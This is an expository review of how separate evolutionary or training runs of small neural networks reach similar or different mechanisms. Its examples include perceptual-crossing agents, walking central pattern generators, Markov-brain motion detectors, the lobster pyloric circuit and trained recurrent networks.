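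Merritt and colleagues also tested what an agent responds to. They took the perpetual crosser they had analyzed in detail and replaced its partner with a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed frequency and over a fixed distance, and couldn't react. For many combinations of frequency and distance, the agent kept crossing the decoy as if it were a partner. So this agent doesn't strictly need a responsive partner, as long as the object moves in a suitable way. Oddly, the combinations that worked did not include the frequency and distance of the agent's own movements. This may partly explain why success with a copy is such a poor predictor of success with a stranger, but they tested only one agent with decoys.

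### Runs that agree

Separate runs on perceptual crossing can also produce much the same solution. *PCE simulation toolkit* describes a version in which the agents had an on/off sensor and the positions of the objects changed from trial to trial. An agent's score was its result on its worst trial, so good trials couldn't make up for a bad one. No network with one or two neurons succeeded from new starting positions, and only two networks with three neurons did. These two are the pair mentioned earlier that have very similar dynamics. In the one that the paper illustrates, the two agents, which run copies of the same network, meet and then cross back and forth, touching at their edges, while their internal states change in perfect synchrony.

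Three of the four-neuron runs also succeeded. Two of these produced solutions like the one just described, but in the third, the agents cross several times and then travel around the ring together. The internal states of the two copies are fairly similar until they start traveling together, then follow completely different paths. Even two copies of one network can therefore be in very different states while they do the task together.

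So four of the five solutions were similar. The sample is small, and the comparison used graphs of activity and movement during trials rather than an analysis of attractors. Merritt and colleagues might well have put some of these networks in different groups if they had looked for limit cycles.

The same study evolved partners in two separate populations, so that the members of a pair no longer had to share a network. This made the task much easier. All ten runs for each network size succeeded, even with a single neuron. In every run the partners developed complementary strategies. In a typical pair, one agent moves slowly and speeds up when it touches something, while the other moves fast and slows down. When they meet, their speeds become nearly equal and they stay together. These partners had evolved together, so their success doesn't conflict with the many failures that Merritt and colleagues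 saw when they paired agents that had not evolved together.

Whether runs agree can depend on what the agents sense. In *The Dependence of Braking Strategies on Optical Variables in an Evolved Model*, Kadihasanoglu, Beer and Bingham evolved agents that move toward an object and must stop as close to it as possible without hitting it. The agents control only their brakes. There were four groups, with ten runs each. One group sensed the size of the object's image, and another sensed how fast the image was growing. A third sensed the ratio of size to growth rate, known as tau, which equals the time left until contact if the agent keeps its current speed. The last group sensed how fast tau was changing.

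In three of the groups, the agents' speeds followed nearly the same pattern from run to run. Agents that sensed image size, for example, braked as hard as they could at the start, coasted, and braked again near the object. In the tau group, the pattern varied. The best agent braked hard at the start, continued to slow down, and then drifted up to the object. Some of the others coasted between two bursts of hard braking, and some kept their initial speed for a while before braking hard.

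Kadihasanoglu and colleagues then evolved ten more tau agents with a score that also rewarded finishing quickly. All ten kept up their speed and braked hard late in the approach. The agents had the same body and information as before, and changing the score was enough to produce similar behavior across the runs. However, the study compared only the agents' behavior, so their networks could still have worked differently.

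Fitzpatrick tried to repeat Beer's circle-and-diamond experiment and wrote up the results in a course paper at MIT. Every agent he evolved for the original task relied on the object's width. The one he analyzed avoided a circle as wide as a diamond and caught a diamond as narrow as a circle. Beer had suggested that the relevant difference might be between smooth and pointed shapes. Fitzpatrick thought Beer's own agent probably relied on width too, but noted that evolution might not have found the same strategy both times.

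He also tried to evolve agents that could tell circles from diamonds of equal width, but his best agent wasn't very reliable. It moved to a set distance from the object at a set time, then drifted closer or farther away depending on small differences in its sensor readings. Width was a much easier cue, and it was available in every run of the original task.

The agents that relied on width differed internally, though. In one, a single neuron had high activity for diamonds and low activity for circles. The agent that Fitzpatrick analyzed had no such neuron, and he concluded that it did the task without anything he could identify as a representation in the usual sense. If he had analyzed the other agent, he would have had a plausible candidate for one.

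## What varied and what stayed the same in evolved walking networks?

Fitzpatrick's two agents relied on the same cue but differed in their internal mechanisms. Two agents are too few to show what all solutions to a task share. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) looked for common features in large populations of networks that make a simulated leg walk. A CPG, or central pattern generator, is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Animals use CPGs for walking, swimming and chewing. These circuits vary a great deal between species, and Beer, Chiel and Gallagher wanted to know whether any general principles hold despite this variation.

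### The leg and its score

The simulated body has one leg. When the foot is up, the leg swings relative to the body, and when the foot is down, the same effort pushes the body along. Gallagher and Beer used this kind of leg for their visually guided walker, and describe two rules that make walking harder. The leg can push only while it is within 30 degrees of its middle position, and the body stops immediately whenever the foot lifts, so each step starts from rest.

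Every network has three motor neurons, one for the foot and two that swing the leg forward and backward. Three-neuron CPGs have no other neurons, while four- and five-neuron CPGs add one and two interneurons, respectively, which can affect the leg only through the motor neurons.

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher evolved one population for each network size, scoring each network by the body's average forward speed. They analyzed the ten best networks from each population, 30 in all. They also worked out how an ideal controller would move this body, which they argued was necessary for telling which differences between the networks' motor patterns affected walking.

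### Dynamical modules

The analysis uses the concept of a dynamical module, which the same three researchers developed in a companion paper. A dynamical module is a group of one or more neurons that switch together from one nearly steady output to another while the outputs of all the other neurons stay almost constant. During the switch, a five-neuron network may behave like a network of one or two neurons with a constant input, which is much easier to analyze.

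A made-up circuit with two neurons shows how modules can produce a rhythm. Neuron F lowers the foot when it is on. The leg swings backward when neuron B is on and forward when B is off. Both neurons have a time constant of 1 and a self-weight of 8, like the neuron in the first section that stayed on or off by itself. F excites B with weight 4, and B inhibits F with weight −4. The biases are −2 for F and −6 for B.

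Suppose F has just turned on. Its excitation raises B's bias of −6 to an effective −2. A neuron with this self-weight loses its "off" state once its effective bias rises above about −2.93, so B has to turn on. The other switches follow in the same way:

| Switch | Why the old state disappeared | What the leg does next |
|---|---|---|
| B turns on | F is exciting it | pushes the body forward |
| F turns off | B is inhibiting it | lifts its foot |
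| B turns off | F has stopped exciting it | swings forward in the air |
| F turns on | B has stopped inhibiting it | puts its foot down, and the cycle repeats |

Each neuron is a module here. While B goes from 10 to 90 percent on, F's output never falls below 0.97, so F is approximately constant during that time. The whole cycle takes about 16 time units.

The approximation can also predict timing. With F held fully on, B takes about 3.5 time units to go from almost completely off to half on. If the connection from F to B is weakened from 4 to 3.2, B's "off" state only just disappears, and B takes about 12.5 time units to make the same transition. The companion paper used modules in this way to explain how long the phases of an evolved CPG's rhythm last and to predict what happens when its parameters change.

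This circuit would walk poorly, though, because its four phases are equally long. For a quarter of each cycle, the foot is on the ground while the leg is still swinging forward, which pushes the body backward. A faster walker would lower its foot and start its backward swing at almost the same time. The two neurons would then form a single two-dimensional module for both changes.

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher enumerated the possible modular structures. By a rough count, the possibilities can multiply quickly as neurons are added. If each neuron turns on once and off once per cycle, and different neurons may switch at the same moment, two neurons can switch in 16 different cyclic orders and three neurons in 704. Most of these orders would not make a leg walk, since the foot has to be down while the leg pushes.

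### The six principles

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher drew six general principles from the evolved networks:

1. Walking performance increased with the number of interneurons.
2. All of the ten best networks of each size could be divided into dynamical modules.
3. The modules were multistable, meaning that each could be switched between several stable outputs.
4. The rhythm was a closed chain in which one module destabilizes another until the cycle returns to its start.
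5. Modules of a single neuron were common, and some of them had a specific function.
6. In many networks the modules themselves changed during the cycle. For example, the foot neuron might turn on together with the backward-swing neuron but turn off alone.

The principles differ in how surprising they are. A larger network can always behave like a smaller one if its extra neuron is left unconnected, so the best possible score can't fall when a neuron is added. The first principle goes further than this, because evolution had to find a good use for the extra neurons in a larger search space. The fourth follows almost automatically from the second and third. If a network keeps moving from one nearly steady state to the next, something must end each state, and in a CPG with no rhythmic input that can only be the rest of the network. The second principle could most easily have turned out false,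 since a network can oscillate without modules.

### How the networks could differ and still follow the principles

The connections and parameters of these networks varied widely. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher found general principles only when they described the networks quite abstractly, according to passages from their paper quoted in reading notes on the website enfascination. At lower levels of abstraction they saw only variability. They counted a recurring pattern as a general principle only if it came with a quantitative theory that could explain and predict.

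They used degeneracy to explain why the networks varied but shared principles. By degeneracy they mean that different arrangements at a lower level can have equivalent functions at a higher one. Three steps lead from a network's parameters to its score, and at each step many starting points can lead to the same result.

The first step is from parameters to neural dynamics. Suppose that the forward- and backward-swing neurons always have opposite outputs, so that the two add up to 1, and that both connect to the foot neuron. Adding 3 to both of these weights and subtracting 3 from the foot neuron's bias then leaves its total input unchanged. Unlike renumbering or reversing neurons, this works only because the two swing neurons' outputs always add up to 1. The companion paper found coordinated parameter changes in an evolved CPG that left its overall dynamics essentially the same.

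Different neural dynamics can also produce the same movement. If the two swing neurons pull equally hard in opposite directions, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 turn the leg as strongly as outputs of 1 and 0.2. The foot neuron's activity can vary even more without changing the movement. In Gallagher and Beer's walker, for instance, it rises and falls slightly while the agent waits, but the foot stays up because the activity remains below a threshold.

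Finally, different movements can get the same score. Suppose the leg pushes the body from rest with a constant acceleration of 1. A push lasting 2 time units moves the body 2 units, and if the leg takes another 2 time units to swing back, the average speed is 0.5. A push lasting 1.5 time units moves the body only 1.125 units, but if the leg swings back in 0.75 time units, the average speed is again 0.5, so selection favors neither gait over the other.

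Degeneracy explains why the networks can vary, but not by itself why the six principles hold. It would also be compatible with networks that walked at the same speed but had no dynamics in common. The shared features may arise partly from what fast walking requires of this body. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher found that they had to analyze the leg's mechanics before they could relate the neurons' activity to behavior.

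### Modules without clear functions

A module can have its own job, such as timing the steps or lifting the foot, and some of the single-neuron modules did. But Beer, Chiel and Gallagher warned that, "in the absence of other constraints", there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as the number of interneurons grows.

The made-up circuit above shows the difficulty even with two neurons. It divides perfectly into modules, yet neither neuron produces the rhythm alone. By itself, F would turn on and stay on, and B would turn off and stay off. In a larger network whose modules change during the cycle, one neuron can belong to several groups and may contribute differently to each. In the passages that enfascination reproduces, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher cite the physiologist Keir Pearson, who made a similar complaint about real nervous systems in 1981. He pointed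 out that interneurons are hard to assign roles to because one neuron may take part in several behaviors and its function may not be well defined.

Gallagher and Beer could explain fairly clearly what different neurons do in their visually guided, 22-neuron walker. They removed neurons selectively and found that the two swing neurons and the leg's angle sensors generate the basic swinging. The angle sensors push the swing pair back and forth between two fixed points. When an object comes into view at one side, a sensory neuron turns off an interneuron that had been keeping the foot up. The foot comes down and the leg takes a step. The foot neuron then turns the interneuron back on, and the foot lifts again.

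However, Gallagher and Beer had decided much of the layout in advance. The two halves of the network had to mirror each other, and most of the object sensors could reach the leg only through four interneurons. This may be partly why the roles were so easy to find. The CPG populations had no such layout, but their networks had at most five neurons. Nobody in that study evolved a large CPG to test the warning about larger circuits, which is based on how evolution works and on a trend in very small networks.

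### Which connection patterns can walk?

Networks with different wiring could still share a modular structure. In 2006 Psujek, Ames and Beer studied how much the wiring matters by examining every possible pattern of connections for networks of up to four neurons and a representative sample of five-neuron patterns. According to enfascination's notes on their paper, *Connection and Coordination*, they found that scores fall on three plateaus, for single steps, coordinated steps and well-coordinated steps, and worked out what a pattern needs to reach each one.

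If we count only the connections between different neurons, three neurons have 64 possible connection patterns and four have 4,096. Five have more than a million, which makes an exhaustive study much harder.

To keep up a walking rhythm, a network needs at least one closed loop in the connections between its neurons, which can be shown without a simulation. If there is no loop, the first neuron in the sequence gets no input from the others, so it settles to a constant output. The next neuron then has a constant input and settles too, and so on. Such a network might swing the leg once, but then it stops. Of the 64 three-neuron patterns, 25 (39 percent) have no loop, compared with 543 of the 4,096 four-neuron patterns (13 percent).

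A loop is only a minimum requirement. A connection pattern that can produce good walking may do so with only a tiny fraction of the possible weights, which evolution would rarely find. Psujek and colleagues therefore also studied how the connection pattern affects evolvability, which is how readily evolution reaches a good solution. enfascination considers the study a good illustration that the same wiring can support many kinds of dynamics, so a wiring diagram alone usually doesn't determine how a network will behave.

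### Beyond the ten best

The 30 networks that Beer, Chiel and Gallagher analyzed closely were the fastest walkers in their populations, and speed may favor modules. The leg pushes hardest when its motor neurons are fully on or fully off, and a slow switch between these states wastes part of each step. Sharp switches between steady outputs also make it possible to divide a network into modules.

Slower walkers might not have them. The two-neuron circuit still oscillates with both self-weights reduced from 8 to 4.2 and the biases changed to −0.1 for F and −4.1 for B, but both outputs drift smoothly between about 0.3 and 0.7, and neither stays constant while the other changes. With a foot threshold of 0.5, the foot would still go up and down, but the leg would push much more weakly. A network like this could rank in the middle of a population, and the second, third and fourth principles wouldn't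 describe it.

The evidence for modules is good for the fastest three-, four- and five-neuron networks evolved for this leg, but much weaker for the average walker. Applying the module analysis to networks from the middle of the ranking would be a fairly direct test of whether they have modules too. The last two principles are also limited because they describe what was common among the networks, so they could be used only to predict what is likely in another network, even one in the top ten.

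Later work has often kept every network that passes a threshold instead of the few with the highest scores. *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* describes 160 evolutionary runs with different seeds for a model of the worm *C. elegans*. The runs first evolved small neural units that could produce a rhythm, then placed these in a full model of the body. Of the 160 runs, 104 reliably matched both real worms' average speed and how often their bodies bend. Selecting networks for matching a real animal's speed also puts less pressure on them to switch as sharply as they can than selecting for maximum speed does.

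## How much can circuits differ when they compute exactly the same function?

Two networks that produce the same walking speed may still move the leg differently, so their behavior can differ as well as their internal mechanisms. A task with only a few possible inputs avoids this problem because a researcher can test a network on every input. If two networks always give the right answer, any remaining difference between them is internal. Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018), in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, evolved networks for such a task.

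### Sixteen patterns

Each network has two sensors side by side, each either on or off. It receives one pair of readings and then another, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible patterns. If the left sensor is on first and then the right one (10→01), something has moved right. The reverse (01→10) is leftward movement. Three patterns count as rightward, three as leftward and the other ten as stationary.

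The standard model of motion detection is the Reichardt detector, which Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed in 1956. It delays the signal from each sensor, multiplies it by the other sensor's current signal, and subtracts one product from the other. If $L_1$ and $R_1$ are the first readings and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the second, its output is

$$L_1R_2 - R_1L_2$$

This is 1 for three of the patterns, −1 for another three and 0 for the remaining ten.

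The evolved networks were Markov brains, in which logic gates connect neurons that are either on or off. Each had 16 neurons: two sensors, two decision neurons and twelve hidden ones. Each gate reads two neurons and sets the next state of one neuron, using one of 16 rules. An AND gate, for example, turns its neuron on only if both inputs are on. If several gates write to the same neuron, any one of them can turn it on. The number of neurons is fixed, but the number of gates, their rules and their connections can evolve.

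A network signals its answer by how many of its two decision neurons are on: two for rightward, one for stationary and none for leftward. In one perfect design, the first neuron computes $L_1$ AND $R_2$ and the second computes NOT ($R_1$ AND $L_2$), so the number of neurons on always equals the Reichardt output plus 1. In another, the first neuron turns on only for rightward movement and the second for everything except leftward movement. The two designs always give the same answer, but when both sensors stay on throughout, a different decision neuron is on in each. Since either neuron can be the active one for each of the ten stationary patterns, the two neurons can produce perfect answers in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different ways.

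Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues evolved 100 populations and kept one of the best networks from each. Seventy-five of these classified all 16 patterns correctly. The run length is 10,000 generations in the paper's text but 2,000 in its table of settings. The discrepancy may matter, because when Tehrani-Saleh and Adami repeated the experiment with 10,000 generations in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2020), 98 of 100 populations produced a perfect network.

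### Removing one gate at a time

Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues removed each gate in turn and retested the network, calling the gate essential if the score fell and redundant if it didn't. The 75 perfect networks had between two and ten essential gates, with a mean of 4.82, and a larger number of redundant ones.

Gate types varied less, at least on average. The same six types (NOR, OR-NOT, AND-NOT, NOT, COPY and EQU) were the most common among both the essential and the redundant gates. Some types may evolve more easily than others, or many redundant gates may be backups for essential ones, which would make them the same types. These are averages over all 75 networks, so individual networks could have used quite different mixtures.

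Circuits with different mixtures of gates can still use the same mechanism. For example, a hidden neuron could store the opposite of a sensor's first reading. A COPY gate would then become a NOT gate, and an AND gate further along would become AND-NOT, but the circuit would work in the same way. This is the logic-gate version of reversing a neuron in a CTRNN. Such a change doesn't alter the number of gates, so it can't explain why one network has two essential gates and another has ten. But the larger circuit may just do the same calculation less directly, for instance by reversing a signal twice. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues classified the circuits only by the number and types of their gates, so it is unclear how many distinct mechanisms the 75 networks use.

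The removal test can also undercount essential gates. Suppose two identical gates write to the same neuron. If either one is removed, the other still turns the neuron on, so the test labels both redundant, even though the network fails if it loses both. The minimum of two essential gates may be such an undercount. In the 2020 repeat, which ignored duplicate gates when counting, no perfect network had fewer than four gates. The average was 7.92, of which 5.23 were essential.

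*ApproxBrain* (2026) also describes a partial backup, a neuron that is useful but not necessary because it can partly substitute for another. The number of alternative circuits in that study also depended on how much error was acceptable. The search found only one smallest circuit at the strict tolerance, but at least three similarly small ones when the tolerance was doubled.

Removing one gate at a time can also overcount the gates a network needs. An XOR gate turns its neuron on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. If a circuit XORs a signal with a second signal, then XORs the result with that second signal again, the two steps cancel out. Removing either step alone ruins the output, so each looks essential, although the network works with both removed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a small XOR network to distinguish circuits that fail when they lose any single part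 from circuits that are minimal in stricter senses.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) describe a similar case in a network they evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron had almost no effect on the score, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. When they removed neurons in many different combinations and averaged the difference each one made, the same neuron ranked as the most influential in the network.

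The motion detectors are small enough to test exhaustively. The largest one in the repeat had 17 gates, which gives 131,072 possible combinations of gates, and checking each one takes only 16 patterns. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search of this sort for a small trained network, but neither motion-detection study included one.

### More gates, same answers

Most of the evolved detectors were more complex than they needed to be. To test whether this was only because evolution had reached complicated solutions by chance and then couldn't simplify them, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues wrote a simple Reichardt detector by hand, with a perfect score, and started 100 new populations from it. The number of essential gates in its descendants grew, although their score couldn't improve. This suggests that the complexity didn't come only from an unlucky history.

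Extra gates did not lower fitness in this task, so they might have accumulated by chance. They might also have protected the networks against mutations. Selection can favor such protection even when every network already has a perfect score, because a network that usually still works perfectly after mutation will have more perfect offspring than a fragile one. Mutations were frequent. At a rate of 0.5 percent per byte, about 25 of the 5,000 bytes in a starting genome would change each time it was copied.

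To separate these explanations, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues measured how sensitive each network was to losing a gate. They removed each gate separately and added up the losses of fitness. Adding useless gates can't reduce this total. For example, a detector with four gates that loses 50 points when any one is removed has a sensitivity of 200. A detector with eight gates that loses 15 points for each has a sensitivity of 120, even though all eight are essential. The descendants were generally less sensitive than the handwritten detector, as one would expect if selection had favored robustness.

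In the abstract, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues state that selection for robustness caused the growth in complexity. In the discussion, they more cautiously allow that it could have evolved without that advantage. That caution seems right, since some descendants became more sensitive than their ancestor. The algorithm also duplicated genes at a rate of 5 percent and deleted them at only 2 percent, which would tend to add gates even without selection. They expect that a lower mutation rate would have produced simpler circuits, but they didn't run that experiment, which would be a good test of their explanation.

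Selection for robustness can also make circuits smaller. In *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) evolved logic circuits of up to 400 gates to compute whether the number of 1s in their input is even, and scored them on every possible input. With an algorithm that favored robust circuits, the first perfect circuits averaged 61 working gates, and circuits then shrank while their scores stayed perfect. Across 600 circuits, the correlation between robustness and the number of working gates was −0.90. Mutations are less likely to hit a working gate when a circuit has fewer of them. Only about 0.5 percent of the mutations that hit a working gate were harmless, so these circuits had hardly any backups.

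The two kinds of network may have evolved in opposite directions because backups are much easier to make in a Markov brain. A single duplication adds a copy of a gate that writes to the same neuron and immediately works as a backup. In the circuits that Milano and colleagues evolved, each gate input comes from a single source, so a backup would need further gates to combine the two signals.

Other evidence suggests that more complex Markov brains aren't generally more robust. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, evolved them to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Among the networks with perfect scores, those with more complex information flow lost more fitness when mutated. The same was true of recurrent networks with a fixed number of parameters, so having more genes to damage can't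 be the only reason. However, Bohm and colleagues measured complexity by counting the links along which information flowed, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one for motion detectors.

### Following the information

Counting gates doesn't show where a network keeps the information it needs. Bohm and colleagues found large differences of this kind in a memory task, in which a network receives a stream of random bits and must report the ones from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 runs, 100 produced a perfect network. In the simplest of the four that they illustrate, each bit passes unchanged from neuron to neuron until it is needed. Another network combines a bit $x$ with the next bit $y$ by XOR, and later combines the result with $y$ again:

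$$(x \oplus y) \oplus y = x$$

Just before the second network reports $x$, two neurons together determine it, but neither one alone carries any information about it. The two networks compute the same function by different methods, so a researcher who looked for the stored bit in single neurons would find it only in the first.

A common tool for tracing information flow is transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000) introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*. It measures how much the past of one neuron helps to predict another neuron's next state, beyond what the second neuron's own past already reveals. To measure the influence of neuron $J$ on neuron $I$ after a delay of $d$ steps, let $a$ be $I$'s present state, $b$ its state one step ago and $c$ the state of $J$ $d$ steps ago. With $P$ for probability, the formula is

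$$T = \sum_{a,b,c} P(a,b,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid b,c)}{P(a \mid b)}$$

The fraction compares two predictions of $I$'s state, one that uses $J$ and one that doesn't. If $J$ doesn't improve the prediction, the two are equal and the transfer entropy is zero. If $I$ copies a random on/off signal from $J$, the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

Transfer entropy does not always identify real influences correctly. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, point out that if two random signals determine a third by XOR, the transfer entropy from each is zero, even though the two together fully determine the third. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami checked the measure against the known wiring of their 98 perfect motion detectors. It detected 73.1 percent of the real influences between neurons and wrongly reported an influence for 7.7 percent of the pairs that had none. Because most pairs have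 none, an average network had only about seven correct detections and 19 false ones.

Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used transfer entropy to compare an ensemble of networks. In a variant of Beer's task, their agents had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. The networks contained spiking neurons, which send brief pulses as most nerve cells do. They made 100 runs for each network size from one to six spiking neurons. No network with one spiking neuron solved the task, but those with two did as well as larger ones. Because the agents' movements affect what they sense and the score depends on distance, high-scoring agents didn't all behave identically, whereas perfect motion detectors do.

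Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo's best three-neuron agent scored 97.8 percent. Two of its spiking neurons were inhibitory and one was excitatory. The excitatory neuron was silent while the agent avoided lines, and fired only during the agent's final adjustments under a circle. They calculated a map of transfer entropy between the spiking neurons for each of 48 trials, then grouped similar maps together. The maps fell into two groups, one for circles and one for lines.

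The score for this separation is 1 − n/48, where n is the smallest number of groups that don't mix the two tasks. The maximum score, with two groups, is about 0.96, reported as 0.95. Agents with higher scores tended to perform better, and every agent in the ensemble with the maximum score performed well, whatever the size of its network.

Other features of the best agent didn't hold across the ensemble. The mix of excitatory and inhibitory neurons varied a lot, even among agents with maximum separation. High fitness didn't require separation either, because some agents with a fitness of at least 90 percent had a separation score as low as 0. That score may exaggerate the difference, because if the grouping uses a single cutoff for similarity, one circle trial and one line trial with nearly identical maps could be enough to produce it. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo describe the silent neuron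 only in their best agent, so it isn't clear how common that arrangement was.

They propose that separate patterns of information flow for each category help an agent perform well, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Good performance could also produce the separate patterns. A successful agent stays under circles to catch them and moves away from lines to avoid them, so it receives different input in the two tasks, which might itself create different patterns of information flow in its neurons. Playing the same recorded sensor input to several agents' networks would help separate these possibilities, because the agents' movements could no longer change what they sense.

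## Why do some runs diverge and others agree?

Separate runs can end with different mechanisms because evolution and training score only what a network does, as with the walking networks. The mechanism a run finds also depends on where the search starts, which changes it happens to make, and which solutions the search method reaches most easily. These factors also help explain why runs on some tasks nearly always find the same mechanism.

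### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known biological demonstration is *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004). It modeled a small circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach, and did not use a search. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neurons fire one after another in a cycle of about 1.5 seconds.

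The model has three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, and each neuron one of five or six sets of internal properties. Every combination was simulated, which made 20,250,000 circuits. About 4 million of these (20 percent) fired in the right order.

For a stricter test, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A model circuit passed if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2 percent of the total, included all 150 combinations of neurons. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in just 0.1 percent of them, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

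The variety persisted under stricter matching. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and looked for others that differed from each by less than 10 percent on every feature. They found groups of 207, 534 and 633 circuits, in which most synapses varied over the full range.

Because Prinz and colleagues tried every combination, the variety can't be due to starting points or to chance in a search. But the successful circuits vary in their parameters, which doesn't always mean that their mechanisms differ. In all of these models, one neuron produces rhythmic bursts by itself and inhibits the other two, so many of the successful circuits may generate the rhythm in much the same way. Real circuits also have to keep working when hormones and other chemicals change the properties of their neurons, and Prinz and colleagues note that this requirement could rule out some of the successful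 models.

### Starting points and search bias

A search finds some successful networks more often than others. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row, with weights $a$ and $b$, and the output must equal the input. Every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ is a perfect solution. If gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce the squared error, it changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by equal amounts, so the difference $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Runs that start with two small positive weights therefore all end near (1, 1). For example, a run that starts at (0.1, 0.2) ends at about (0.99, 1.01). A run that starts with a large weight can end far from (1, 1), as when a start at (0.1, 2) leads to about (0.49, 2.06).

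All these solutions do the same calculation, but in other tasks the starting weights can determine which mechanism a run finds. Turner and colleagues traced the different solutions of their two-neuron network to its initial weights, which matter because gradient descent usually goes to a solution that is easy to reach from where it starts.

In evolution, by contrast, mutations change weights in random directions, so nothing keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, and a population that has reached $ab = 1$ can drift along the curve of perfect solutions. Selection for robustness to mutation would limit this drift, because small random changes do the least damage at (1, 1). In this example, both methods tend somewhat toward the same solution, for different reasons.

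### What makes trained networks more alike

Huang and colleagues measured how four factors affect the agreement between runs. Their 3,400 recurrent networks learned four tasks:

- remembering the latest pulse on each of several channels (the flip-flop task)
- judging which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger (delayed discrimination)
- producing a sine wave of a requested frequency
- keeping track of a position from speed and direction (path integration)

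The researchers trained the networks for each task until they reached a similar error, then compared their behavior, dynamics and weights. For behavior, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and measured how much the error varied across networks. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis to measure the average distance between pairs of networks. For weights, they renumbered the neurons to make the networks match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance.

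| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior in longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties on complex connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay, or asking for a second output. In one version of delayed discrimination, the network also had to report how much the two pulses differed. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics became more consistent, which fits the "contravariance principle" of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that a harder task has fewer solutions. But the weights became less alike. Harder tasks moved them further from their random starting values, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the solutions to such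 tasks also lie further apart.

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity. When it is weak, the network keeps most of its random initial connections and learns to extract an answer from the activity they produce, so its dynamics still reflect its own random start. When feature learning is strong, the task shapes the activity, so the networks' dynamics become more alike even though their weights change more during training. Huang and colleagues changed the strength of feature learning directly, so their results are good evidence that it causes these effects. They suspect that behavior in longer trials varied more because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

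Their measure of weights probably exaggerates the differences somewhat. It corrects for how neurons are numbered but not for reversed signs, so two equivalent networks could appear to have different weights. Stronger connections would make this false difference larger, which may explain part of the increase in the table's first two rows.

Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant to isolate the effect of size. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to have weaker feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike, so simply training a larger network may not increase agreement. The study's dense comparison of sizes on the flip-flop task covered networks of 32 to 512 neurons, so it is also poor evidence about evolved controllers with three or four.

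The last factor was a penalty added to the training error. One version favored low-rank weight matrices, which a few simple patterns can describe, and the other pushed many weights toward zero. Both discouraged structure that the task didn't need, so the runs had fewer ways to differ.

These results are all averages over pairs of networks, so a lower average distance could mean that a rarer mechanism has disappeared, or only that networks with the same mechanism have become more similar. Huang and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether these factors change how often runs find each of several distinct solutions.

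### One task, one mechanism?

Two earlier studies of trained networks seem to contradict each other. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task often share the same underlying dynamics (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019), but Turner and colleagues found several kinds of dynamics for each of their tasks.

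Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks per task, with 30 seeds for each of 96 designs. The designs differed in network type, the neurons' output function, the number of neurons and the penalty on large weights. They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by looking for linear transformations to align one network's activity with another's. The geometry depended heavily on the design. In one test, trained and untrained networks with the same output function resembled each other more than two trained networks with different output functions did.

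In the flip-flop task, they then started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where its state went, to map the routes between fixed points. These maps were very similar across designs. Networks that produced sine waves had one fixed point for each requested frequency, and the state circled around it. In the third task, context-dependent integration, a network must add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The networks kept the running total on an approximate line of fixed points.

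The agreement wasn't complete, though. In the integration task, the arrangement of fixed points still depended somewhat on the neurons' output function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10 percent of the total, because their method couldn't compare these with the rest. Those networks are the obvious place to look for a different mechanism.

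Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on each of three other tasks. In delayed discrimination, some networks stored the size of the first pulse by staying near a fixed point, while others used a limit cycle. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks followed the same path of states during both intervals, and the second pulse sent the state back to an earlier point on the path. Others used separate paths. Four kinds of solution accounted for 93 percent of the networks.

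The type of network affected how common each solution was. One kind of solution was the most common among gated recurrent units, which have built-in controls on how quickly their state changes, but it was rare or absent among the 400 ordinary networks.

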